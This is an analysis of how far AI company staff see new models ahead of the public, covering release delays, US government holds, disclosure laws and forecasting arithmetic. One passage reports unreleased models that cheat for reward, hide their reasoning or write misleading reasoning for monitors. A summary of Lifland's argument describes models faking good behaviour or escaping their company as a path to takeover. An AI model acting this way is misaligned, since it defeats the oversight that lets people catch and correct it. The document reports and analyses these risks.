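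Companies also restrict some information on purpose. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post about whether to work at a frontier company, argues that companies will reserve key information for senior researchers and restrict access further as the stakes rise. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their cryptography findings in this way. If companies keep doing this, junior employees will have the least advantage over the public on the discoveries that matter most for timelines.

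Staff can also be badly wrong about their rivals. Buck has heard that while OpenAI was keeping its work on reasoning models secret, its staff wrongly assumed that other companies already knew about the method. If so, they would have overestimated how close their rivals were to the next big advance. Still, some companies follow rumours about their competitors closely, and Buck often gets good gossip about one company from friends at another.

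This gossip also helps outsiders, and every leak reduces the employee's advantage. The public learned about Mythos from a leak, for example, before Anthropic was ready to announce it. Staff also tell Buck a fair amount that isn't widely known but that their employers don't mind him hearing. The information he doesn't hear is mostly commercially sensitive, so the value of a job to someone like him depends on how much those secrets reveal about the future of AI.

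Working at a company can even make a forecaster worse informed in some ways. Another reader of Buck's post suggested that employees who are sure their company has the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it. The reader compared these employees to established companies that knew about competing startups but considered them irrelevant.

In early 2026, METR's testers may have had a wider view of unreleased models than any company's employees. They had access to models from four companies at once, along with the models' private reasoning and non-public information about the pace of progress. Someone at Anthropic could have known far more about Mythos, but probably couldn't have compared it with OpenAI's or Google's internal models. METR couldn't publish everything it learned. Each company could redact non-public information about itself or quietly withdraw from the exercise.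 The public report came out on 19 May, two months after the assessment period ended.

### How much weight can these estimates bear?

Buck doesn't say how many staff he asked, where they worked or how much their answers varied. The staff were presumably people he knows, and he knows many of them through AI safety. Safety staff and people who train the next model could give very different answers, even at the same company. Buck says he isn't very sure of his figure.

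His estimate and Greenblatt's aren't independent either, because the two work at the same organisation and probably hear from many of the same people. METR's comparison is the best check on their estimates because its testers used the internal models, but it covers a single month, when Anthropic had an unusually strong internal model. A month earlier, when Opus 4.6 had just gone on sale, the gap might have looked much smaller.

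Staff also have reasons to overstate or understate how far ahead they are. A large lead makes their company look stronger to investors and recruits. It also helps people who joined for safety reasons justify that decision, since access to information is one of the main arguments for working inside. Reporting a small lead makes the company seem more open and gives regulators less to worry about. It's also safer for staff who have signed confidentiality agreements, because saying "we're months ahead" prompts people to ask what the company has.

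Even an honest employee may find the comparison hard, because it requires knowing what outsiders know. Someone who hears about a new method in a meeting may not notice when the rumour reaches researchers elsewhere, and so may still think it is secret. Buck would like someone to run a proper survey. For timelines, the most useful question would be how far an employee's median date for the Automated Coder would move if they forgot everything that wasn't public.

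## Whether the lead will lengthen: competition, government holds and disclosure rules

Any survey of staff would describe the lead at one moment, and companies and governments can change it quickly. Both changed it in the second half of 2026, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Competition, revenue and leaks

A model that a company holds back loses value every month. If it starts five ECI points ahead of its rivals, they catch up in a little over four months at the current rate of progress, and after that few customers have a reason to pay extra for it.

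Anthropic came under this kind of pressure in July 2026. It was short of computing power and had planned to remove Fable 5 from its monthly subscriptions and offer it only to customers who paid by usage. Willison (2026) argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol made this untenable, because people would not pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription that lacked the company's best model. From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans. Fable 5 was already on sale, but a company with an unreleased model faces the same problem when a rival launches something better than its current product.

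Companies also need revenue to pay for the next model. A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said people overrate the chance of companies keeping models secret, since each company has to raise "another $20 billion every year" and show investors growing sales. Investors don't always punish a delay, though. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so investors may not have expected the pause to reduce sales much.

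Leaks, such as the one about Mythos Preview, shorten the information lead but not the access lead.

### What makes companies wait

Safety work lengthens the access lead only if it delays the public more than it delays staff. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay about slowing AI development. In it he disclosed several delays at his own company, which affect the lead in different ways:

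| Anthropic's step | Staff get the model | The public gets the model | Access lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the start of pretraining from November to January | later | later | about the same |
| Pausing general release of new models to improve misuse safeguards | at the same time | later | longer |
| Limiting internal use of one model during further tests | later, for many staff | at the same time | shorter |
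| Trying a two-week wait before a new model helps train future ones | at the same time | at the same time | the same |

Press reports disagreed about whether the six-week delay applied to the public release or to pretraining. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied it to the public release. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that pretraining would be delayed by at least six weeks, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes a training delay. The pretraining version is more likely to be right, because Anthropic had mentioned a pretraining delay to Axios six days before the essay. A six-week delay to the release would have given staff 1.6 ECI points of additional foresight, but a delay to pretraining gives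 them none, because they can't learn anything from a model that the company hasn't started training.

Nolan reported in September that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two security incidents, and that OpenAI had a similar two-week pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than adopt a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts last.

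A company can also spend money to make safety work faster. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported using over 700,000 GPU hours (measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips) to search automatically for ways around the model's safeguards, which would take 10,000 of those chips about three days. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before its launch. Human testing is harder to speed up, and OpenAI still spent several weeks on testing and fixes.

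Scarce computing power is another reason to delay releasing a model, because researchers can't use the chips that serve customers. A scientist who used to work at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1,000,000 in salaries. If that is roughly right, a company with a good research model could earn more by using it than by selling access to it, at least until it needs cash.

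Companies also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A PhD student in the same study expected companies to respond by distilling their best models themselves and selling only the smaller copies. Staff would then keep their access lead on the original models indefinitely. Rivals could still train on the copies' outputs, but the copies would be weaker than the originals.

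The last reason is that a model good at AI research helps a company build its next model, and selling it would help competitors build theirs. Anthropic plans to keep its Model 2 for itself, possibly for this reason.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or government action. The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use.

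Participants gave these reasons, counted by the number of interviews in which each came up:

| For keeping models internal | Interviews | For releasing them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for funding and revenue | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
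| | | Outside customers find valuable uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to an interview. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Ten came through personal connections or recommendations from other participants. The sample is small and not random, and most participants had no inside knowledge of how companies decide on releases. The researchers used Claude to sort the interviews into the categories behind the counts of ten, four and six, and didn't measure whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

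The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so some of the predictions can now be compared with what happened. The study defined the models as "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Companies have since sold models that meet this loose standard, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, which many of OpenAI's own employees use by default. The ten who expected secrecy were wrong about the weakest models that fit the definition, but judging by Model 2, they may be right about stronger ones.

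Participants listed government intervention as a force against secrecy. One frontier company scientist thought that if a company kept such a model to itself, "the FBI would raid them". But when the US government intervened in June 2026, it kept models away from the public.

### The government holds of June and July 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary arrangement. A company can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence for new models.

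Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power on Anthropic. It issued an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had launched three days earlier. The directive required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

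The dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models already on sale and found that they could do the same tasks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the same standard would halt every new release in the industry. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique over 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

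By then the government was also holding back GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced it on 26 June but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The administration later approved a broad release, and the public got the model on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

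| Restriction | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 unavailable to the public | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 off limits to Anthropic's foreign staff | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 available only to selected partners | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |

These holds were short. The public lost access to Fable 5 for as long as it takes AI to progress by 0.7 ECI points, and waited for GPT-5.6 for as long as it takes to progress by 0.5. The information lead hardly changed, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published test results for both models. The Fable order also cut off some people inside Anthropic from Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the government gave Anthropic's foreign employees an exemption for Mythos 5 on 26 June.

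The hold was probably a small part of the total wait for GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Pietro Schirano, who runs the AI company MagicPath, wrote at the launch that he had been testing the model "for months". He may have started with an early checkpoint, but OpenAI's staff must have had some version for at least as long. Their lead was therefore probably two months or more, much longer than the 13 days between announcement and release.

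Future reviews could take longer. The executive order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait for that stage to end too. Thirty extra days would add 1.2 ECI points to the lead, and the draft's 90 days would have added 3.5. A company can avoid most of this delay by letting the government test a model while its own testers are still working on it. Anthropic has promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, but it hasn't promised to wait a fixed time. OpenAI gave the government its preview in June but objected that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

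The legal basis for a compulsory hold is also uncertain. Mayer Brown called the Fable directive unprecedented because the Commerce Department had not previously treated remote use of software as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a long gap between two releases is due to a government hold or a failed training run. The order allows the government to classify the tests it uses to decide which models to cover. Fortune reported in August that the administration didn't plan to publish the finished framework, including its thresholds and its list of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

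### Models that companies may never release

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had sold. According to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. People at both companies were discussing whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

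The sources were most concerned about control, because the models had become difficult or perhaps impossible to contain in internal tests. Reinforcement learning had made them more capable but also better at cheating to get a high score. Researchers had relied on reading the models' written reasoning to catch cheating, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for whoever was monitoring them. Insiders disagreed about whether these problems could be fixed.

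An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither spokesperson disputed that the models exist or are much stronger.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and the results in mathematics support the claim that the models are strong. But "far more powerful" is imprecise, and the sources may have been thinking of mathematics and cybersecurity, where the evidence is clearest. Employees who are worried about a model also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who aren't. The story doesn't say when staff got the models. If they got them in September, the lead in late November was under three months, even if the jump in capability was unusually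 large.

The report is still hard to dismiss because of its timing. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 a week earlier and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 two weeks earlier, so the lead should have been close to its shortest. If the companies had far stronger models even then, they had released models well behind their best.

Mills also described a compromise that some people favour, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders get products for particular fields, such as science or office work. Together with the commercial pressures, this suggests that the lead will depend on the kind of model. Companies will probably keep releasing strong general models every few months, with an access lead of weeks or a few months. They will probably hold the models that are best at AI research for longer, and some permanently. That would leave outsiders further behind on the capability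 that matters most for the Automated Coder, even if the average lead stayed the same.

### The case against delaying only the release

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a wider gap between internal and public models would be dangerous. About four months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, he argued in *Beware delaying public deployment* that companies and governments shouldn't delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

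He argues that an AI takeover would begin inside a company that uses a model for AI research, where the model helps build a stronger successor. If the first model has goals that nobody intended, or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals on. After enough rounds, one of its successors is capable of taking over. A safety check before that model's public release comes too late, because the model may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release or escape from the company. It is better to intervene before a model starts doing research inside the company.

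Delaying only the release doesn't remove that danger, and it creates other problems. The public and policymakers have less time to understand what AI can do, and power becomes more concentrated in the company with the best models. Safety researchers outside the company have to study weaker models. Giving selected partners access helps, but Lifland believes it misses most of the benefit of a full release.

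The main objection is that people could misuse a public model to build a biological weapon or attack important computer systems. Lifland accepts that delaying release probably reduces this risk in the short term, but he thought the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models was low and that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. He is unsure of the effect over the next one to five years, because gradual releases show defenders what to prepare for, while a sudden release after a long delay could catch them unprepared. He also concedes that permanently keeping public models well behind internal ones might be the best protection against misuse for some time, although it would take great discipline and cost a lot of money.

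The misuse objection has become stronger since Lifland wrote, because Astra may have critical cyber capabilities and both companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. He acknowledged that future models might bring harder trade-offs, and his recommendation still permits a company to delay release if it slows its own use too. Anthropic's decision to limit internal use of one model fits that advice better than its pause on general releases does.

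Another drawback of public release, which he thinks may be the largest, is that rivals can use the model to speed up their own AI research or copy it through its outputs. He still guesses that the benefits are greater. In a footnote, he proposes that companies should release models able to automate most or all of AI research before using them for their own research. Staff would then have no lead in using such models for the work that matters most to timelines. No frontier company has adopted this rule, and the reasons for secrecy that Field and colleagues collected make it unlikely that one will adopt it voluntarily.

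### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which follows it closely, takes effect at the start of 2027. The EU AI Act has its own rules for large models. Much of what these laws require is about models that a company releases, but they also reach some internal ones:

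| Law | What the company must disclose | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its general policy for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | the public | continuously, with a yearly review |
| SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
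| SB 53 | A transparency report with risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | the public | by the time of release |
| RAISE Act | A similar transparency report | the public | by the time of release, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model passes a threshold of training computation | the European Commission | within two weeks |

The summaries in the second row are the most relevant to timelines, but forecasters don't see them because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The summaries cover risk, so a company could in principle report that the danger is low without giving a benchmark score or estimating how much the model speeds up research.

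The schedule is also slow compared with recent leads. If a company assessed a model like Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day its staff got it, a three-month schedule might not require the company to send its summary until late May. Anthropic published the system card almost seven weeks before that. The state could learn about a model with a typical access lead later than the public does.

The EU's notice can arrive earlier, because a company has to send it once it knows that training will pass 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But the act mainly governs models that companies place on the European market. How far it covers models that only a company's own staff use is open to legal interpretation, and those are the models outsiders would most need to hear about. The notice also doesn't go to the public.

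None of these laws requires a company to tell the public when staff start using a new model or how capable it is, so the company mostly controls the information lead until release. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress could give companies even more control. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

Independent evaluators may help forecasters more than these laws do. According to Johnson, Anthropic has placed staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. How much outsiders learn from them depends on what Anthropic lets them publish, and METR's October assessment was heavily redacted. The British government's AI Security Institute may be losing access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that neither company would let the institute test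 their new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The institute publishes some of its findings, so forecasters would lose a source of information if it lost access.

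## How much a few months' early sight can improve a forecast: the arithmetic

Staff saw most of the recent models with usable dates a few weeks to a few months before the public did. Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much that lead can improve a forecast. It also undermines a popular explanation for why insiders expect AGI sooner than other people do.

### Good and bad surprises have to balance

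Suppose an Anthropic employee gives the Automated Coder a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and is about to see the first test results for a new model. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance they will be very strong, in which case she would raise her estimate to 70%. She must then lower it to 30% if they aren't, since 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. If she would instead stay at 40% after weaker results, her estimate should already be 47.5%.

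A forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that name. Forecasters can expect to change their mind, but not in a known direction. An employee who says "I'll probably expect AGI sooner once I've seen the next model" already has a reason to expect it sooner.

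The rule also applies to average arrival dates, and so to the gap between insiders and outsiders. Take two groups who start with the same beliefs and see the same public evidence, except that one group also sees new models early. Some of those models will be better than expected and some worse, so over many models the differences between the two groups' average dates should roughly cancel out. If insiders expect earlier dates year after year, early sight alone doesn't explain it. They probably started with different beliefs, or they interpret the same evidence differently.

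A single surprising model can still explain a gap at one moment. Everyone at a company sees the same model, so an unexpectedly strong one can rationally shift thousands of employees' forecasts in the same direction at once, and their agreement is then only one piece of evidence. Several surprises in a row can also go the same way if they share a cause, such as everyone having underestimated the pace of progress. But good forecasters would correct for that after a few models, so it is a poor explanation for a gap that lasts many years.

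Forecast dates should also move later as time passes without AGI. A forecaster who gives AGI a steady 2% chance of arriving each month expects an average wait of 50 months. If a month passes without it, the average wait is still 50 months, so the average date is now a month later. This likely small delay is offset by the small chance that AGI arrives that month, much earlier than the average date. Staff who have moved their dates earlier for years without AGI arriving have therefore moved them in the opposite direction from usual.

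The rule doesn't hold for medians, which are what people usually quote as their timelines. Suppose AGI has a 55% chance of coming in 2028 and a 45% chance of coming in 2040, so the median is 2028. If new evidence is equally likely to raise the 55% to 70% or lower it to 40%, the average probability stays the same, but the median either stays at 2028 or jumps to 2040. A steady drift in an insider's median is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a steady drift in their probabilities.

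### How far should a forecast move?

The total movement of a rational forecast is also limited, on average. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) measured uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". This is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at p = 50%. They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in p, and proved that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

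Their example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads:

| Tosses | Estimate before, between and after | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

All four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. This equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, which falls to zero by the end.

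The proof starts with a single step, in which the estimate goes from p to q. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is then (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)], which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster already knows p, and the no-drift rule makes q equal p on average, so the expression averages zero.

Evidence can still leave someone less certain. In the coin example, a first toss of heads raises uncertainty from 3/16 to 4/16. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for the Automated Coder. The project replied that more data should narrow it on average, but that the forecast could easily get wider. If timelines came to look longer, the probability would spread over more years.

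Augenblick and Rabin also proved a version for quantities such as dates: the expected squared change in the forecast's average date equals the expected fall in its variance. An insider can therefore have good reason to disagree noticeably with outsiders while being only slightly more accurate. Suppose an outsider's forecast has a standard deviation of 24 months and early access removes 5% of the variance. The insider's standard deviation is then 23.4 months, only 2.5% smaller. But the variance removed is 28.8 (5% of 24²), and the square root of 28.8 is 5.4, so the insider's average date will typically be about five months earlier or later than the outsider's.

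An insider who moves their forecast twice as far as the evidence justifies loses that small gain and ends up no more accurate than the outsider. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin examined more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Staff at AI companies may be especially prone to overreacting because they see a steady stream of small results.

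### If uncertainty falls evenly

The benefit of a lead is simple to estimate if the variance of the forecast date falls by the same amount every month and reaches zero when the event happens. If an insider with a three-month lead knows today everything the public will know in three months, the lead removes a share of the variance equal to the lead's length divided by the time left until the event.

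For an event five years away, three months is 5% of the time left, so the lead removes 5% of the variance and cuts the standard deviation by 2.5%. For an event one year away, it removes 25% of the variance and cuts the standard deviation by 13%. The table gives the cut in standard deviation for other cases:

| Lead | Event 5 years away | Event 2 years away | Event 1 year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
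| 3 months | 2.5% | 6.5% | 13% |
| 7 months | 6.0% | 16% | 35% |

Buck estimates that a job at a frontier company is worth 2.5 months of foresight, which would put most employees slightly below the middle row. GPT-4's seven-month lead, the longest of these, would have improved a five-year forecast by only 6%.

The model assumes the finishing date is known, which is obviously wrong, since the date is what people are trying to forecast. The model is most useful for showing that the same lead can improve a forecast of a near event five times as much as a forecast of a distant one.

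### If the forecaster extends a trend

Many timelines work by extending a line on a chart, and for those a lead can be worth more. Suppose capability rises in a straight line, forecasters get one measurement a month, and each measurement has an independent error of the same typical size. With n months of data and an error variance of σ², the uncertainty about the slope is:

variance of the slope = 12σ² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

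For records longer than a few months, this is very close to 12σ² ÷ n³. The variance falls with the cube of the record's length because a longer record has more points and spreads them over more time, and both make the estimate of the slope more precise.

| Months of public data | Months the insider has | Cut in the slope's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 29% |
| 24 | 27 | 16% |
| 24 | 31 | 32% |
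| 60 | 63 | 7% |

A lead therefore helps most when a trend is new. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9 times since October 2025 rests on about a year of data, so three more months would help a lot. But Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR did the analysis, and a forecaster can't use extra data to determine which analysis is right.

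The calculation also overstates insiders' advantage, because three months of early sight usually gives them one new AI model, and so one new measurement instead of three. Adding a single point at month 27 to 24 months of data cuts the slope's standard deviation by 8%, about half the reduction from adding three points.

New trends are hard to measure even for people with all the data. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original time-horizon study that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points. At that pace, someone who thought AI was ten doublings away from their threshold would have expected to wait 30 to 50 months. Seeing a seventh data point early would have helped, but it wouldn't have settled how fast progress was.

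### The finish line is less certain than the trend

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, a forecaster has to know how fast AI is improving and what level of ability it must reach. A better view of the trend doesn't reveal that level.

Suppose uncertainty about the trend contributes 12 months to the forecast's standard deviation, and uncertainty about which level counts as transformative contributes 24. If the two are independent, their variances add, so the total is √(12² + 24²), or 26.8 months. The leads from the trend model reduce only the smaller part:

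| Forecaster | Trend | Required level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with 24 months of data | 12.0 months | 24 months | 26.8 months |
| Insider, 3 months ahead | 10.1 months | 24 months | 26.0 months |
| Insider, 7 months ahead | 8.2 months | 24 months | 25.4 months |
| Someone who knows the trend exactly | 0 months | 24 months | 24.0 months |

A three-month lead improves knowledge of the trend by 16% but improves this forecast by only 3%. A forecast made with perfect knowledge of the trend would still have a standard deviation of two years.

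The 24 months is an invented figure, but disagreements among forecasters suggest it isn't too large. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader with a physics background suggested that an AI might be a superhuman coder once it could reliably do tasks that take a person about a month. Eli Lifland's estimate for the Automated Coder, given in the project's own documents, was tasks that take a person 125 years. Task length would have to double about 10.6 times to get from the first estimate to the second, which would take 2.6 to 3.8 years at the two doubling times METR has published. Many people expect the trend to steepen, which would shorten that time.

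The final forecasts differ a lot too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

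These three colleagues built the forecasting model together and have seen much the same evidence, yet their medians differ by up to 26 months. An outsider deciding whom to trust is therefore choosing mostly between interpretations of that evidence, and a few more months of data would probably not have brought them into agreement.

### Jumps and new methods

Both models assume steady progress, which the record doesn't fully support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

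If most of the uncertainty disappears in a few jumps, the average lead is no more valuable, because the total uncertainty to resolve is the same. Insiders learn very little during most three-month periods and a lot during a few, so the value of early sight depends on whether the company has had a jump that the public doesn't know about yet.

A new method is the most valuable kind of jump to see early, because it can change the rate of progress for years. Suppose the Automated Coder is 30 ECI points away. Reaching it would take 60 months at 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning training, and about 26 months at 14 points a year. An outsider who gives a new method a 20% chance of raising the pace from 6 to 14 expects to wait 53 months on average. An insider who learns whether the method works should move that forecast 27 months earlier if it does and 7 months later if it doesn't.

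In this example, four out of five insiders would correctly move their forecasts later, and the fifth would move theirs earlier by enough to keep the average unchanged. The fifth also learns far more than either toy model allows for with a lead of a few months. OpenAI's staff were somewhat like that fifth insider when they had early results from the method behind o1, but those results only gave them a reason to raise the 20% probability of the faster pace, not to treat it as certain.

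METR's November report on Anthropic may be a more recent case. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Such a surprise can justify a large change of mind, and Anthropic's staff could have noticed at least some of the speed-up before METR published.

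### What people learn by using a model

Early access could also help forecasters estimate the required level, where most of the uncertainty is. If using new models cut that uncertainty from 24 months to 18, the total would fall from 26.8 months to 21.6. That is a bigger improvement than perfect knowledge of the trend would bring.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon the Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At METR's doubling times, this change makes his forecast date for the Automated Coder about five to seven months earlier. He made the change after the model's public release, but Anthropic's staff had used the model before then and could have drawn the same conclusion earlier.

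Direct use might also show how far there is left to go. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues favoured a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. By Kokotajlo's estimates, it doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The required level matters less here, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only about three and a half months. But the date depends heavily on the uplift today:

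| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Time until an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper end of a METR study | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months |

Someone who knew which row was right could settle a disagreement of 20 months. Insiders seem well placed to know, because the models are speeding up their own work.

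People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Participants in METR's (2026) survey on the use of AI tools reported a median speed-up of 3 times but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work, and METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even these answers. Lifland and colleagues think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift too. METR's uplift study may instead underestimate it, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A company with good internal measurements could estimate uplift more accurately than any of these sources, but an employee who only has a strong impression of being faster may know little more than an outsider who has read the surveys.

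More data doesn't always settle whether AI has reached a given level. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had extensive private information from Anthropic. It agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. If experts with that much access can't say for certain whether a threshold has been crossed, an ordinary employee is unlikely to learn exactly where a future threshold lies by using a model for three months.

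A short lead could be worth much more than the toy models suggest if it brings early knowledge of a new method or good measurements of how a model affects real work, but not if it brings only early benchmark scores for a model that is roughly on trend.

### Why near events are different

As the event gets closer, the same lead covers a larger share of the time left. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define it as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. If it arrives in September 2027, it was ten months away when they wrote. In the first toy model, a three-month lead would then remove 30% of the variance and cut the standard deviation by 16%.

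Uncertainty about the required level should also shrink near the event, because people can start checking directly whether it has happened. An employee doesn't need a theory of which time horizon matters if the company has stopped assigning coding work to people. In the extreme case, the company reaches the milestone before announcing it, and its staff know the date while outsiders are still forecasting it.

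Seeing new models a few months early barely improves forecasts of distant events. Someone who expects AGI around 2045 would conclude that a three-month lead improves an insider's forecast by less than 1%, while someone who expects it in late 2027 would conclude that the improvement is more than ten times as large. These two people could therefore agree on how early staff see new models and still disagree about whether to defer to the staff.

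## How far forecasts moved when hidden models were revealed

When a company reveals a model that its staff already use, outsiders learn much of what the staff knew. Comparing outsiders' forecasts from before and after the announcement gives a rough measure of how useful that knowledge was. If their timelines barely change, seeing the model earlier wouldn't have helped them much. A large change is harder to interpret because forecasters sometimes overreact, but it does mean they thought the news mattered.

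### Early users of GPT-4

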